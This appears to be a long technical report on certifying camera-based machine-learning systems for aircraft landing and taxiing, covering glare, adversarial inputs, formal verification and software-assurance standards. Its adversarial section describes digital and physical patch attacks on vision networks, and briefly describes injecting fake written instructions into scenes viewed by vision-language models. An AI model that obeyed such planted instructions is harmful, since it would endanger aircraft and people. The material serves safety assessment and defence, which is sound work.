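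A runway guidance system did better in real flights with the sun in view. Daedalean and FAA's *Daedalean / FAA VLS Project Report* describes tests of the system on a Cessna 182 in Florida in March 2021. Early in an evening flight, it gave useful guidance despite severe glare and the sun in the camera's view. On the approach that the report uses to illustrate glare, the system locked on about 1.4 nautical miles from the runway, compared with 1.9 on the first approach of a midday flight. The difference may be due to training data rather than glare, because the developers had recorded only two training approaches to the runway in the glare example and 25 to the midday runway.

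After sunset, the system failed to find a runway that the FAA pilots could see. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than what the pilots saw. Those settings probably helped earlier in the flight, when there was too much light.

Larger collections of real images may not contain much more glare. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026) describes an Airbus runway detector trained on 6,730 images from 95 airports, by day and night, and tested on images from 38 other approaches. If the sun were in view on one approach in 20, that test set would include about two such approaches. Developers can also add the effect artificially. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, from Airbus' innovation centre Acubed, describes applying filters to simulated runway images to imitate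 saturation and exposure control. Only flight images can confirm whether such filters reproduce the way a real lens scatters light.

*SNAP* (2025) reports the best controlled experiment, though it did not involve aircraft. Researchers photographed objects such as cups and keyboards in a blacked-out room at every combination of shutter speed, aperture and sensitivity, then ran 16 object detectors on the pictures. The detectors did worse as the exposure moved away from normal in either direction, and worse on overexposed pictures than on underexposed ones. When they found an object, they usually still located it accurately. Most of the loss came from objects they missed or misnamed, which is more dangerous for a taxiing aircraft than an error in position. *SNAP* also reports that 50% to 80% of the images in common training sets were taken on automatic settings, so most networks have been trained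 on few badly exposed pictures.

### Remedies and their costs

Better exposure control is the cheapest remedy because it needs no new hardware. The software can set the exposure for the part of the picture that contains the runway and let the sky clip. However, the system then has to locate the runway before it has a well-exposed image of it, and a truck in deep shadow beside a bright runway may come out black. Exposure control also cannot help when glare overlaps the runway.

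A high-dynamic-range camera combines several exposures, or uses pixels with more than one sensitivity. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares pictures of road scenes at increasing levels of saturation. At the higher levels, a standard detector found nothing in the saturated pictures but still found objects in the high-dynamic-range versions. The usual method takes three exposures in succession. If each takes 33 milliseconds, an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second moves 7 metres during the three exposures, and the software has to line up three different views.

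The paper's alternative is a modulo sensor, in which a full pixel resets to zero and keeps counting, so one exposure is enough. Software must then work out how many times each pixel reset. The comparison assumed ideal cameras. Neither design removes light that the lens has scattered across the picture.

Each pixel in an event camera reports changes in brightness relative to the existing level. Makers commonly quote a dynamic range of 120 dB or more, and there is no exposure to adjust. However, the camera produces almost no signal when the aircraft is standing still in front of a parked truck, and flickering lamps produce a flood of signals. Developers would also have to collect new training data, because networks built for ordinary pictures do not work on this output.

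The sun is less likely to overexpose a thermal infrared image, because at 10 micrometres it is only about 400 times as bright as a runway on a warm day, compared with perhaps a million times in visible light. Laser Focus World's *Optical "autopilot" lands aircraft with camera-only reference system* reports that the C2Land project's research aircraft, which landed automatically in 2019, carried a second type of camera for poor visibility. Thermal cameras are expensive and have lower resolution. They also cannot read a sign whose letters and background are at the same temperature, and modern LED runway lights give off too little heat to show up well. A thermal camera would therefore help much more with detecting vehicles in low sun than with reading signs.

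Polarising filters, which photographers use to reduce reflections, work best when the camera looks steeply down at the water. The camera sees the puddle 20 metres ahead at a shallow angle, where an ideal filter would weaken the reflection by only about a quarter relative to the rest of the scene. At dusk, the filter would also block half of the available light.

Algorithms can tolerate some loss of image detail. Fritsch and colleagues trained their detector to find the edges of the runway as well as its corners, because an edge can remain partly visible when a corner is hidden or outside the picture. This should also help when glare washes out a corner, although their experiments did not isolate that case. *RAWild* (2026) describes a detector that works from the sensor's raw readings and adjusts to their brightness distribution. Without that adjustment, its results became noisier, most visibly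 in overexposed pictures. Neither approach can find a truck that lies wholly inside a clipped area.

The remaining option is to avoid using the system when the sun could shine into the camera. Daedalean and FAA limited their system to daylight with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. Near Paris in March, this rules out about half an hour after sunrise and half an hour before sunset. In Oslo on the shortest day of the year, the sun stays above 5 degrees for only about 2 hours 40 minutes. The limit applies whichever way the aircraft is facing, so it also excludes landings with the sun behind. Applying it only when the sun is within 30 degrees of the camera's direction would recover about five sixths of the lost time, if runways pointed in all directions equally often. The aircraft can calculate that angle, so the crew would not have to judge it.

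A 5-degree limit covers the mirror reflection on a normal approach, but not the reflection from a puddle in front of a taxiing aircraft. It also would not have prevented the failure in the simulated landings if the angle there was the sun's height. It does not cover solar panels, floodlights or lasers. For these, the applicant still has to use pictures from the actual camera and lens to show that the algorithm either works or reports low confidence.

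## Adversarial inputs, between safety and security

A sharp, well-exposed picture can still mislead a neural network if someone has altered it to do so. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial input. The change may be too faint for a person to notice, or as obvious as a poster on a wall. Boniol and colleagues worry that attackers could use such pictures against an aircraft. They also note that searching for them can reveal how unstable a network is, which an authority would want to know even if nobody ever attacked.

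### How small changes add up

The simplest possible network multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the sum is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The attacker does the most damage by brightening every pixel with a positive weight and darkening every pixel with a negative one. All the changes then push the answer the same way, and it moves by

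ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

An ε of 0.01 is about 2.5 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. If every weight also has a size of 0.01, the answer moves by 1.3 centimetres in a network with 128 inputs and by 100 metres in one with a million.

This comparison is a little unfair, because networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights. A fairer comparison is between the attack and random noise of the same size. Noise brightens some pixels and darkens others without regard to their weights, so most of its effects cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. If the weights are all about the same size, the attack is 11 times as strong as noise for 128 inputs and 1,000 times as strong for a million. A network can therefore pass thousands of tests on noisy pictures and still be severely vulnerable to attack.

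Real networks are not linear, but many are built from units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear as long as no unit's input crosses zero, so the same sum applies to small changes. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed this explanation in 2015.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, measured the effect on a simulated taxiing aircraft. They shrank each picture to 128 grey values, partly hoping to make the network harder to fool. In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. They then used a search program to alter the pictures, which the network received once a second, and look for a sequence that would take the aircraft more than 10 metres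 from the centreline.

| Largest change to each grey value | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | The aircraft stays within 5 metres of the centreline |
| 0.027 | The search finds no way off the taxiway |
| 0.028 | The aircraft leaves after 26 altered pictures |
| 0.035 | The aircraft leaves after 21 |
| 0.040 | The aircraft leaves after 11 |

The largest of these changes is about 10 steps out of 255. Random changes had far less effect. When Julian and colleagues tried 5,000 random patterns on each picture at 0.035 and kept the worst, the aircraft still stayed within 5 metres of the centreline.

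At 0.040 the program could push the aircraft left with every picture until it ran off the taxiway. At 0.035 a constant push was too weak, so the program first turned the aircraft right and then swung it sharply left. Engineers who test pictures one at a time would not find this sequence, because it depends on how the aircraft responds to a series of modest errors.

### Digital and physical attacks

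In a digital attack, someone changes the pixel values after the camera has recorded them. This requires access to the data link or the computer, and an attacker with that access might find it easier to send false steering commands. In a physical attack, someone puts a poster, a sticker or a light where the camera will see it. They don't have to touch the aircraft, but the pattern has to work despite the effects of printing, distance, viewing angle, weather and the camera's image processing.

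An attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can use them to calculate the most damaging change. Without the weights, in a black-box attack, the attacker may have to design the pattern on another network and hope that it also works on the target. Manufacturers are unlikely to publish their weights, so black-box attacks look more realistic for aircraft. But every aircraft of a type would carry the same approved network, possibly for years, so one leaked copy would expose the whole fleet to white-box attacks.

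Some attackers only want a vision algorithm's output to be wrong, while others want a particular wrong output. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), a study of attacks on drones, points out that an attacker who only makes the output wrong cannot control where the drone goes. The attack it presents is designed to steer the drone.

The runway experiment in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024) was entirely digital. The network estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway, its position relative to the approach path and its attitude. The researchers trained it on altered pictures as well as clean ones as a defence, then ran seven attack algorithms on 2,221 synthetic and 103 real pictures from LARD, a public set of runway images. The network's average error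 rose from 19.5% to 21.4% on the synthetic pictures and from 26.3% to 29.0% on the real ones, while rival networks got significantly worse.

The defence would probably perform worse in service than it did in these tests. Li and colleagues used the same seven attack algorithms to make the training and test images, so the results do not show how the network would handle an attack it was not trained on. The error is also an average over six quantities, including a distance and several angles, so it does not show whether an aircraft would have missed the runway.

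*CHAI* (2025) also describes attacks that place misleading written instructions in the scene viewed by a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. In a landing task with simulated rain, the attack succeeded 72% of the time against GPT-4o and 62.5% against InternVL. Both models are now old, and models of this kind are far from being certified as landing aids. But a taxiing system has to obey written airport signs, so a developer who used such a model would have to show that it could tell real instructions from fake ones.

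### Whether a pattern survives distance and angle

Sceptics argue that a physical attack may work in a laboratory photograph but will rarely keep working as the viewpoint moves. For a taxiing aircraft, the stopping distance determines how far away the attack has to work. An aircraft moving at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. A pattern that hides a truck only at shorter distances should not cause a collision, because the interpreter will already have detected the truck and the aircraft will be braking.

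Several published attacks work only at distances well under 25 metres. *TPatch* (2024) reports tests with a self-driving vehicle on closed roads. In the best run of 150 consecutive pictures, the attack hid real objects 100% of the time and created false ones 86.4% of the time, but it worked only up to about 6 metres, which an aircraft covers in 0.6 seconds. A false object could still cause a sudden stop, which is a nuisance on a taxiway and more serious on an active runway.

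*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports the strongest effect when volunteers wore the pattern 1 to 1.5 metres from the camera, with acceptable results up to 30 degrees to either side. The researchers tested each combination of distance and angle 20 times. Even 20 successes would show only, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate was above 86%.

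*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that the effect of every pattern tended to fade, but with large spikes where an attack worked again. The suspected causes are losses in the camera and changes in ambient light. Because of these spikes, an applicant can't show that a pattern is harmless by testing it at a few distances, even though an attacker can't count on it working.

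The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from *CDUPatch* (2025). In its road tests, detectors consistently missed vehicles carrying the pattern at 10 to 80 metres, a range that extends well beyond the 25 metres the aircraft needs to stop. The attack worked best at viewing angles of up to 50 degrees, and it transferred to detectors the attacker had no inside knowledge of. The same pattern worked on both visible-light and infrared detectors, so a thermal camera that helps against glare is not automatically an independent check against a deliberate attack.

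Landing is harder to attack than taxiing. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a board two metres wide covers 100 pixels at 20 metres but only 10 pixels at 200 metres, and an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second covers that distance in under three seconds. An attacker would need something much larger, or a light. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes similar difficulties for cameras that look down from the air, where distance, scale, viewpoint and weather all vary more than on the ground. It also cites evidence that a pattern's effect can vary strongly between cameras because they process images differently.

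Much of the research on hiding aircraft and vehicles concerns such overhead pictures. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) cites about ten such studies. These studies provide little evidence about a camera a few metres above a taxiway, which sees a vehicle from the side, against a cluttered background, and for much longer.

Visual odometry has also been attacked. According to *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Nemcovsky and colleagues placed patterns at fixed positions, in simulation and in the real world, and severely disturbed an odometer's estimate of the distance travelled over whole sequences of images. That odometer was a neural network. A geometric odometer like eVO should cope better, because it treats a stationary poster as a set of stationary points, which may even help it. It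 would still be vulnerable to repetitive or moving patterns, as it is to the slats and the buses.

The need to work despite movement is no longer a good reason to dismiss physical attacks. There is still reason to doubt that a particular attack would work on a particular aircraft, because so much depends on the camera and the light. An attacker who can get close to a taxiway also has much simpler ways to cause harm.

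### Searching for natural weak spots

Engineers may want to test a vision algorithm with adversarial inputs even if they do not expect an attack. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) set physical attacks aside in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey by Airbus and the Toulouse computer science institute IRIT. They still want evidence of robustness to small input changes because an aircraft will meet noise, unusual cases and faulty sensors.

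In the taxiing simulation, for example, Julian and colleagues saw from the altered pictures that the program had steered the aircraft across the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes, where the network was easiest to fool. The program had no information about the dashes beforehand. When they replayed the same alterations from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway only when it crossed the line between dashes. The gap is an ordinary feature of a taxiway, and worn paint would make it longer. An engineer can add it to the hazard list and collect pictures of it.

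However, a search like this does not show how often the aircraft will get into trouble. The program treated small changes as more likely than large ones, but ignored how improbable the pattern was. If noise were equally likely to brighten or darken each of the 128 values, the chance of it reproducing the worst pattern in a single picture would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Weaker patterns would also do some damage, but nobody knows how much more likely they are. An applicant can use the result to choose test conditions, but can't put it in a fault tree.

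In 2020, Boniol and colleagues reported that few strong countermeasures existed for the many attacks that researchers had demonstrated. They described three kinds of defence: changing the training data or the inputs, changing the network, and adding a separate detector for abnormal inputs.

### A gap between the safety rules and the security rules

The FAA excludes intentional acts from its definition of an external event. The security rules do address intentional acts, but they concern "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", so they may not cover a misleading board deliberately placed beside the taxiway.

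The FAA has handled aircraft cybersecurity through special conditions, which are extra rules for a single design, since the Boeing 787. It issued 68 of them from 2013 through 2022. FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed to put their substance into a permanent rule, section 25.1319. Applicants would have to identify and assess security risks, mitigate them as far as safety requires, and write the maintenance procedures that keep the protection working. EASA made a similar change to CS-25 in July 2020, using wording from an FAA advisory committee. The accepted way to comply is to follow DO-326A, known in Europe as ED-202A, and its companion documents, which set out a security process parallel to the safety assessment.

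The American rule was probably not yet in force in mid-2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported on 1 June that the FAA had just issued another set of special conditions, for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200, because current standards did not adequately address the added connectivity.

The 2024 proposal defines an unauthorised electronic interaction as a human action that could affect the aircraft through unauthorised access to its information or system interfaces, or through their misuse, disruption or alteration. The definition includes malware and the effects of external systems, but excludes "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming". Elsewhere in the proposal, the FAA writes "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming", so it is unclear whether jamming is a kind of physical attack, but both are excluded.

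A painted board almost certainly does not count, because it is a physical object and nobody needs authorisation to place one where a camera can see it. One could still argue that the camera is a system interface and that the board disrupts the information passing through it.

A light beam that blinds the camera probably doesn't count either, because light is an electromagnetic wave and using it to drown out the picture is very close to jamming. A projector that throws false markings onto the pavement is harder to classify. The FAA lists satellite navigation data among the possible sources of vulnerability, which suggests that false information sent by radio can count, and a projector sends false information in much the same way, using light. An applicant should ask the authority about it.

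The rules would clearly cover someone who used a maintenance laptop to replace the network's weights or the airport map. They therefore apply to most digital attacks and to few, if any, physical ones.

The usual remedies would not work well here even if the rules did apply. Under the special conditions, applicants isolate a system from unauthorised access or protect it with barriers. A camera cannot be isolated in this way and still be useful, because people outside the aircraft can always change what is in its view. The FAA also leaves threats from people who gain physical access to the aircraft, such as cutting its wiring, to other federal agencies. A board stands beside the aircraft, so it would presumably fall to airport security, whose staff have no way of knowing which posters confuse a neural network.

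False radio signals are a more familiar version of the problem. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by congressional auditors, found in September that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats to air traffic but had not finished assessing the risks and remedies. EUROCAE, the European body that publishes ED-202A, has a report on information security for AI due at the end of 2026. Proposals written specifically for vision may also leave adversarial inputs unaddressed, since the training-data requirement that Boniol and colleagues suggest is limited to non-adversarial variations.

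An applicant does not have to wait for the authorities to settle this. The interpreter's malfunction is a failure whoever caused it, so the safety team can work out what a misleading pattern would do to the aircraft. The security team can judge how difficult the pattern would be to create, and use that judgment in place of the usual probability.

### Proving that small changes are harmless

A search that finds no attack leaves open the possibility that a better search would. Formal verification can close that question for a limited set of changes. The property engineers usually try to prove is local robustness, which for a network *f* and a picture *x* means:

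if no pixel changes by more than ε, then |f(altered *x*) − f(*x*)| < τ

The tolerance τ should come from the aircraft's requirements. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was to follow the centreline to within 1.5 metres. If the network's estimate were normally off by up to half a metre, small pixel changes could be allowed to add at most another metre of error.

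A tiny network with two input pixels shows how a proof works. The pixels are *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, and each may change by up to 0.1. One internal unit calculates *a* + *b* and another calculates *a* − *b*, and both replace negative results with zero. The output is the first unit minus the second, which is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the original picture. Suppose we want to prove that the output never falls below 0.5 for any allowed change to the pixels.

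Interval arithmetic carries the limits forward one step at a time. Pixel *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and *b* between 0.3 and 0.5. The sum therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the difference between 0 and 0.4. The output lies between 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2, so the proof fails.

The property is in fact true, because the output is always (*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = 2*b*, which lies between 0.6 and 1.0. The interval method ignores the two units' dependence on the same pixels, so it allows for a combination of values that can't happen. This looseness usually gets worse with every layer, so on a deep network the method may prove nothing useful even when the network is robust.

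Exact methods avoid the problem by separately considering the cases in which each unit is positive or zero. A network with 32 such units, like the one in the taxiing simulation, has up to 2³² cases, or about 4.3 billion. Good software rules out most of them without checking each one, but Julian and colleagues still designed their network to have as few units as possible. Networks for full-size pictures can have millions of units. Boniol and colleagues noted in 2020 that most verification work dealt with problems with few inputs, and questioned whether verification would ever be usable for vision in general.

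Aviation researchers have since made progress by narrowing the question. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) describes the verification of an Airbus network under development. The researchers considered noise, brightness and contrast, and avoided nearly 60% of the calculations by reusing earlier results. The network was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. This may be because, as in the linear example, the effects of positive and negative weights largely cancel when every pixel brightens by the same amount, whereas worst-case noise makes them all add up.

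*VerifIoU* (2024) extends interval methods to networks that draw a box around an object, such as a runway. It calculates limits on how much the predicted box overlaps the true one, which is closer to what a landing system needs than a guarantee about a label. *LARD 2.0* (2026) mentions another study that verified a network that finds key points on the runway, which software can use to calculate the aircraft's position. It cautions that research on vision-based landing typically relies on private data or a single simulator.

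### Camera movement and new objects

The pixel limits in these proofs poorly match how images change on an aircraft. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns by one degree, the middle of the picture shifts by about 17 pixels. A pixel that was on a white line may now be on asphalt, so its value changes by far more than 0.03. Even the next picture from the same camera will usually fall outside the range the proof covers. An ε large enough to include it would also include a vast number of meaningless images, and no network could pass.

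*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026), from the aircraft company Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, deals with camera movement directly. When the camera views a flat surface, geometry determines exactly where each pixel's value comes from after the camera moves. The software follows a pixel's brightness as the camera turns, draws straight lines above and below the resulting curve, and uses a limit on how fast brightness can change to shift the lines until they are certain to enclose it. An ordinary verifier then carries these bounds through the network. The only unknown is the camera's angle or position, instead of thousands of separate pixel values.

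The method was up to 89% faster than earlier work, with limits up to 7% tighter. Applied to a network that decides whether a runway is visible, it revealed weaknesses to camera movement. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, to keep the calculation manageable. The method also assumes a flat scene with no object blocking another, which suits runway markings but not a baggage truck, and it does not cover lens flare or snow.

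*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) aims to verify the most important property, that the aircraft stays on the runway and returns to its centre. The researchers trained a second network to generate runway pictures from the aircraft's position, its heading and a few other numbers, which let them verify the two networks together over those few inputs. The guarantee holds only for pictures the second network can produce, so it does not cover snow if that network never learned to generate it.

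A proof about small changes in pixel values does not cover a new object in the scene. A truck that fills 40 by 30 pixels occupies about 0.1% of a million-pixel picture, but it may change each of those pixels by half the brightness scale. Engineers could instead try to prove a property that allows any pixel values within a small square of the picture. For a square of 40 by 40 pixels, the proof would have to cover every combination of values at more than 900,000 possible positions.

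Even that would be the wrong property for a truck. Local robustness means that the answer stays the same, which is what an applicant wants if the square contains a sticker, but the answer has to change when a truck appears on an empty taxiway. In thick fog, a truck might darken its part of the picture by only 0.02. If engineers had proved that no change of up to 0.03 per pixel could alter the network's answer for the same scene without the truck, they would also have proved that the network would miss the truck.

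## Meeting software objectives and the new machine-learning standards

Proofs and test images are evidence about how a finished network behaves, but DO-178C, the software standard, mostly covers how developers produce the software. They must work through four stages to show that the software does what its requirements state and nothing else. High-level requirements state what the software must do. Low-level requirements and an architecture then describe how it will do this, in enough detail for a programmer to start work. The last two stages are the source code and the executable program. Each stage has its own objectives, and the number of objectives increases from DAL D to DAL A.

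Boniol and colleagues sort the objectives that matter most for vision into five groups: complete requirements, traceability and compliance, coverage, determinism, and bounded execution time. They conclude that vision software can meet only the objectives for complete requirements and bounded execution time. This is too pessimistic about determinism. Their conclusion about coverage is also odd, since a neural network can reach full code coverage with a single test picture.

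### Requirements and traceability

Visual odometry fits the four stages fairly well. A high-level requirement might be that the odometer reports a high covariance whenever its position is wrong. The low-level requirements describe each module in pseudo-code, including RANSAC, which removes bad matches by repeated random sampling. A reviewer can start at the line of code that turns a pixel shift into a distance and trace it to the triangulation module, then to the requirement to report a position.

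Boniol and colleagues still doubt that developers could show compliance between the stages, because airport scenes can be ambiguous and, in an algorithm-associated hazard, the code no longer does what its requirements state. However, the problem affects only one link. Beside the passing buses, the code does what the low-level requirements describe, but the method itself doesn't meet the covariance requirement one stage higher. A reviewer could find this without running the code. The developer would then have to add a way to detect moving scenery, or limit the requirement to scenes where most points are stationary and tell the safety engineers about the limit.

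Developers of a neural network can write a high-level requirement, such as detecting every vehicle within 100 metres, and they can write the code that multiplies and adds. But nobody can write the low-level requirements in between, which would explain how to recognise a vehicle from its pixels. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that developers may not be able to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking requirements down in the usual way.

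Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements and move training to the system level, before DO-178C applies. A network is a list of simple arithmetic steps, so a programmer can turn it into code and test the code against it. This approach has a precedent in control engineering, where engineers often draw a control law in a modelling tool and DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, lets them use the model as requirements for the code. However, an engineer who draws a control law can explain every block in it, while a network's weights are set by training and not chosen by anyone.

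Dmitriev and colleagues also considered storing the weights as a parameter data item, a table that the program loads like a configuration file. DO-178C would then require developers to verify all program behaviour that results from the table, which they believe is impossible for a large network.

If a neural network has a million weights and has to detect trucks, people and signs, nobody can trace each requirement to the weights that serve it. This doesn't matter at DAL D, where the standard has no objectives for low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a neural network can meet every DAL D objective. They seem to be right, but only because those objectives don't require this traceability. That may be acceptable for an advisory display whose failure has minor effects, but it doesn't help the ONERA taxiing system, which needs DAL B.

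### Full coverage from one picture

Developers test software against its requirements, then measure which code the tests ran. At DAL C, every statement must run at least once. At DAL B, every decision must also evaluate to both true and false. At DAL A, the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's result on its own. If the tests never run some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

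The method works well when the software's behaviour depends on its branches. If braking software has a special case for wet runways and no test involves one, the measurement shows that those lines never ran. The code for a typical network layer has almost no branches. It loops over the units, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero, so one picture runs every line. If the picture gives one unit a positive total and another a negative one, the only decision has been both true and false, and because it has a single condition, even the DAL A measure is complete.

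Dmitriev and colleagues cite a study in which one randomly chosen input covered 100% of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, make the same point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Developers could therefore cover all the code of a truck detector with a single picture of an empty hangar. Coverage would probably still be 100% if they replaced every weight with a random number.

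Researchers have proposed measures based on which units each test image activates, but Dmitriev and colleagues thought many of these methods were at an early stage. There are far too many combinations of active and inactive units to test them all.

Code coverage is more useful for the odometer, which has branches, such as one for too few points. But a test drive across a sunny, empty apron could run every line of RANSAC without including a moving bus. For both functions, the choice of test scenes matters more than code coverage.

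### The same answer every time

Boniol and colleagues define determinism as a single response to each input, and consider random algorithms a serious obstacle to it. But they also write that RANSAC draws pseudo-random samples. A pseudo-random generator calculates each number from the one before, so the starting number, called the seed, determines the whole sequence. With a fixed seed, the odometer draws the same samples every time engineers replay a recording.

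If the software resets the random seed for every image, a failure can repeat. Suppose every sample RANSAC draws from one image contains a bad match. If the aircraft is standing still, the next image may well contain the same points in the same order, so the software draws the same bad samples again. This may continue until the software rebuilds its map, up to a second later. With new random numbers, the next image would almost certainly have been fine.

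Developers can avoid this by setting the seed once, at power-up, and recording the generator's state along with the images. The same sequence of images then produces the same outputs, although the same image on its own may not. This is a minor drawback, because the odometer's outputs depend on earlier images anyway.

A trained network with fixed weights usually uses no random numbers, but it can still give slightly different answers for the same picture because computers round the result of each addition. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small units and may combine their results in whatever order they finish. Developers can fix the order, but this usually slows the computation. Durand and colleagues, for example,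 developed their runway detector with the software library PyTorch in its deterministic mode.

Both functions can therefore meet the determinism objective. Determinism makes testing and accident investigation much easier, but the answers can still be wrong. A deterministic network that misses a truck in a particular image will miss it every time it processes that image.

Execution time is also manageable. A typical network does the same number of calculations for every image. The software that then removes duplicate boxes takes longer when there are more objects, so developers have to limit how many boxes it processes.

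The odometer needs a limit on its random draws. Suppose each one takes 20 microseconds. Then 200 draws take 4 milliseconds, but the 3,300 that heavy rain might require would take 66, and the next image arrives after 50. If the software stops at 2,000 draws, it finishes in 40 milliseconds. With 80% of the matches wrong, the chance of not drawing a single good sample is

(1 − 0.2³)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷

per image, or about once in 130 hours of heavy rain. The time limit has turned a timing problem into an accuracy problem, which safety engineers have to include in their calculations. The software should also count draws instead of watching the clock. Otherwise a busy processor would complete fewer draws, and the answer would depend on what else the computer was doing.

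### A runway-sign reader at DAL C

Above DAL D, applicants must address the objectives for low-level requirements. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tried to meet them for a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. They considered three uses. Showing the signs to a pilot would need DAL D. Warning the crew, or braking, when the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission would need DAL C. Fully autonomous taxiing would need DAL B or A. They had already built the DAL D version and upgraded it to DAL C by adding another network and a monitor.

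| | Original network | Added network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and names signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which proposes locations and then examines them |
| Main image-processing part | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Training pictures | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people built the two networks, and the requirements also call for different hardware. The monitor passes on the original network's answer only if both networks report the same kind of sign and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. It measures the overlap as

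shared area / total area covered by the two boxes

and accepts anything above 0.32. Two boxes of the same size could be more than half a width apart and still pass. The researchers chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, so it doesn't show how accurate the position needs to be.

Dmitriev and colleagues argue that each network needs only DAL D, while the system as a whole reaches DAL C, because the monitor should catch a mistake by either network. They examined 23 objectives that DAL C adds and machine learning affects. They report meeting 14 directly and covering four more by testing the networks instead of the final program. They justify the remaining five by the architecture.

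Those five objectives include the difficult ones. The networks' weights still do not trace to requirements, nobody can measure how well the tests cover the weights, and statement coverage still means very little. The argument is that these gaps matter less when an independent network would have to make the same mistake. The detailed analysis of the fifth objective, which concerns how software components exchange data and control each other, does not rely on the architecture. According to the analysis, traditional methods would work, but applying them is outside the scope of the study.

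The architecture protects well against a programming mistake or a gap in one set of training images, but much less well against a bad input image, because both networks receive the same one. If glare hides the sign from both, there are no detections to compare. If only one network finds the sign, the monitor suppresses the warning, so the rest of the aircraft would have to treat an invalid output as a reason for caution.

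The data requirements are also narrow, covering three American airports in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, at distances of 10 to 16 metres. An aircraft braking at 2 metres per second squared can stop within 16 metres only if it is moving at 8 metres per second or less. The requirements include dawn and dusk but do not mention glare. Every picture came from a simulator. A tool linked each picture to the requirements it served, which makes gaps easy to see. It listed 552 pictures in one dataset, 48 of them with snow. Even if the system read all 48 correctly and they were independent, its error rate in snow could still be about 6%.

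The same argument would not work for a DAL B system. Under the usual rules for assigning levels, two independent components can each be one level below the function they share. Two networks sharing a DAL C function can therefore each be assigned DAL D, where the objectives for low-level requirements no longer apply. If the function were DAL B, each network would drop only to DAL C and would still have to meet the objectives that the architecture was meant to avoid.

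Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite the sign reader as evidence that conventional development processes can work up to DAL C, but consider standard verification methods insufficient above that level. For collision avoidance, they check a network against a complete table of right answers and store a correction for every entry it gets wrong. The networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the corrections handled the rest. This guarantees the right answer at every point in the table, but no such table exists for every possible picture of a taxiway.

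### Learning assurance

EASA adds objectives for the learning process. It defines learning assurance as planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in that process. The network must also perform as required, cope with new data and tolerate disturbances. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W.

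For the taxiing system, the developer would start by defining the operating domain, which might include dry and wet pavement, daylight, visibility of at least 800 metres and a list of airports. Werner considers this definition a key part of the developer's argument, but finds little guidance on how to turn assumptions about the aircraft into requirements for the network.

Developers have to derive data requirements from the operating domain, specifying which conditions the images must cover, how accurate the labels must be and where the images may come from. They then check the data against those requirements. They keep separate data sets for training, choosing between versions of the network, and final testing. If the domain includes wet pavement at sunset and the data contain no images of it, a reviewer can point out the gap before training starts.

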